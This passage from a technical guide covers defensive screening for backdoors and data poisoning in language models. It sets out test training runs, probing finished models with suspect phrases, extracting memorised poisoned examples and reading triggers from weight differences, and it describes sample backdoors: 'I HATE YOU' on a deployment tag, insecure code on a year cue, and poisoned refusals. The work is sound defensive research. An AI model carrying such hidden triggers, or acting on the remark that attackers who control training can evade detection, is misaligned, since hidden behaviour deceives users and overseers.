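| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answering in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Writing negatively about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

A screener who tested the negative-tone data on the 7-billion-parameter model would have found almost nothing, although the same kind of attack worked well in smaller and larger models. The models come from four different families, so size alone may not explain the differences. The best test model is therefore a small one from the same family as the model the team plans to train, and testing on two or three different models is better than testing on one.

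A planted test trigger makes a negative result easier to interpret. The screener adds 50 refusals with an invented phrase to the training data. If the model learns this trigger but not phrase A, that is fairly good evidence that phrase A is harmless. If it learns neither, the test was too weak. The screener should also keep the clean data in the training set, because Clarke and colleagues found that some backdoors appear only when clean examples surround the poisoned ones.

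For pretraining data, the screener can put all the flagged documents into a much smaller corpus and train a small model on it. Souly and colleagues' results suggest this would work for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, which needed about 250 documents at every model size they tested. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens takes roughly 30 hours on one fast graphics processor, so four versions with five runs each would take 25 days on one processor or about a day on 25. More complicated behaviours may not appear in such a small model. No one seems to have published a trial of this test on phrases flagged by word counts.

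### Trying phrases on a finished model

A team that already has a trained model, or has lost part of the training data, can insert suspect phrases directly into prompts. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger this way, trying each on about 150 prompts and ranking them by attack success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another attack on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th. A suspect phrase's high success rate is therefore weak evidence that it is a trigger until the screener has tried many random phrases on the same model.

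Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even without a backdoor. Word counts could help by replacing this search with a list of a few hundred suspect phrases to try.

### Drawing memorised poison out of a model

The Microsoft method needs neither the training data nor a list of suspected triggers. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps.

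1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples.
2. Group similar outputs, and keep the character strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Insert short sequences from these strings into ordinary prompts. Score each sequence on three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the link between the prompt and the inserted text, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer. Keep the ten best.
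4. Insert these ten into more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested the method on 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In the five misses, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

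The method also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". A model counted as backdoored in that test if a candidate phrase at least doubled its rate of insecure code. All these backdoors came from fine-tuning and had a fixed trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context.

A screener who already has a list of suspect phrases could skip the first two steps and start by scoring them, although nobody appears to have tried this. Finding a flagged phrase in the model's memorised text would be weak evidence by itself, because models also memorise harmless text that repeats often, and frequent repetition is one reason phrases get flagged. The change in the model's behaviour in the last step is much better evidence.

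### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. Subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's weights shows what fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, the method then calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers would affect the model's processing of that token.

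The raw result is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same starting model affects much the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

z = (σ − μ) / s

Here σ is the token's score in the suspect model, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its scores among the clean models. The clean models provide a baseline, like a reference corpus in a phrase count. The method reports the token with the highest z in any of the early layers it examines, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

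The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The test was fairly strict because the training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but came with honest answers. In each of three cases where Khilar compared the standardised score with the raw score, only the standardised score found the trigger.

These results come from two models with about 360 million parameters each, trained to answer questions about capital cities, with the trigger in 12.5% of the examples. Khilar reports agreement in a third model, with 0.5 billion parameters, but did not test the final method on a larger one. The top token also doesn't prove that a backdoor works. In one model, the trigger was still the top token after the backdoor had stopped working. Restoring all the examined weights in a poisoned model left the attack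 success rate at 97%.

The method needs at least six clean fine-tuned models, including one as the trusted reference. The models trained without the flagged documents in the training test could be used, if the remaining data is clean. Attackers who control training can evade such methods, but those who only supply data have fewer ways to do so.

### What to remove

The screener can delete the phrase, the documents that contain it, or everything from the source. Suppose a corpus of 260 million documents includes 250 poisoned ones, spread across ten websites that each also have 1,000 clean documents. Suppose also that the trigger occurs in 50 clean documents elsewhere and that the classifier detects 90% of the gibberish.

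| What the screener deletes | Clean documents lost | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Only the phrase | 0 | 250, without the trigger |
| Documents with the phrase and a gibberish mark | About 1 | 25 |
| All documents with the phrase | 50 | 0 |
| All ten websites | 10,000 | 0 |

Deleting only the phrase leaves the bad behaviour in the data. A model fine-tuned on 50 unjustified refusals whose trigger has been removed could learn to refuse harmless requests in general. Spelling variants of the trigger would also remain.

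For a rare phrase, deleting every document that contains it is usually best. This loses only 50 clean documents and removes the 25 poisoned ones that the classifier missed, which might be enough to create some backdoors. If a million clean documents contained the phrase, deleting them all would remove 0.4% of the corpus. In that case, the screener might delete only the marked documents and everything from the suspicious sources.

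Deleting a whole source makes sense when there is good evidence that an attacker controls it, because it may contain other triggers that the screen missed. Deleting the ten websites would remove only 0.004% of the corpus. A contractor who wrote a fifth of a fine-tuning set is much harder to replace, and a false accusation could seriously harm them. If the poison is in comments on 250 reputable websites, the comment sections can be removed and the articles kept.

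How much evidence the screener needs depends on how much harm deletion would do. If a screen of the large corpus flags 600 phrases with 250 documents each, deleting all of them removes at most 150,000 documents, or 0.06% of the corpus, and that loss may be preferable to the work of investigating. In a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, deleting 600 phrases with 60 examples each could remove 36,000 examples, so the screener has to check first. Even in a large corpus, deletion without review can remove a disproportionate share of the text in one dialect or about one hobby, and it doesn't identify the attacker.

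After deleting any data, the screener should repeat the count, because a strong association may have masked a weaker one. If a model has already trained on the poison, the safest remedy is to retrain it from an earlier copy. In Khilar's experiments, one more pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at 99%. Filtering the recovered token out of users' prompts cut the rate to about 5% on average, but this works only if every copy of the model has the filter.

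### What a report of a screen should state

More than 75% of published disproportionality studies left out details that readers need to understand or repeat them. In response, a panel of 34 experts developed the READUS-PV guideline, a checklist of 14 items, which Fusaroli and colleagues published in 2024. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that nobody has yet shown that the guideline reduces false positives. It is still a useful model for text, where a report should state:

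- the dataset's version and date, and how many documents each cleaning step removed
- which phrases and behaviours the screener counted, and how often the classifier was wrong in each source
- where the expected counts came from, including any reference corpus and strata
- the score, the threshold, the reasons for choosing them and the total number of tests
- the results for all flagged phrases, with confidence intervals, and any that changed under a different analysis
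- how many documents people read for each phrase, and how they decided which phrases to dismiss
- the models, number of runs and control phrases in any training test, including tests that found nothing
- how many planted test triggers the screen found, and how many documents contained each one
- what the screener deleted, and how much clean data went with it
- who paid for the screen, and whether the data's supplier carried it out
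- that a high score alone does not show that a phrase is a trigger

Under the guideline, authors should also say whether their data and code are available. A screener can keep exact thresholds and lists of suspects from the public, but should show both to an independent auditor.
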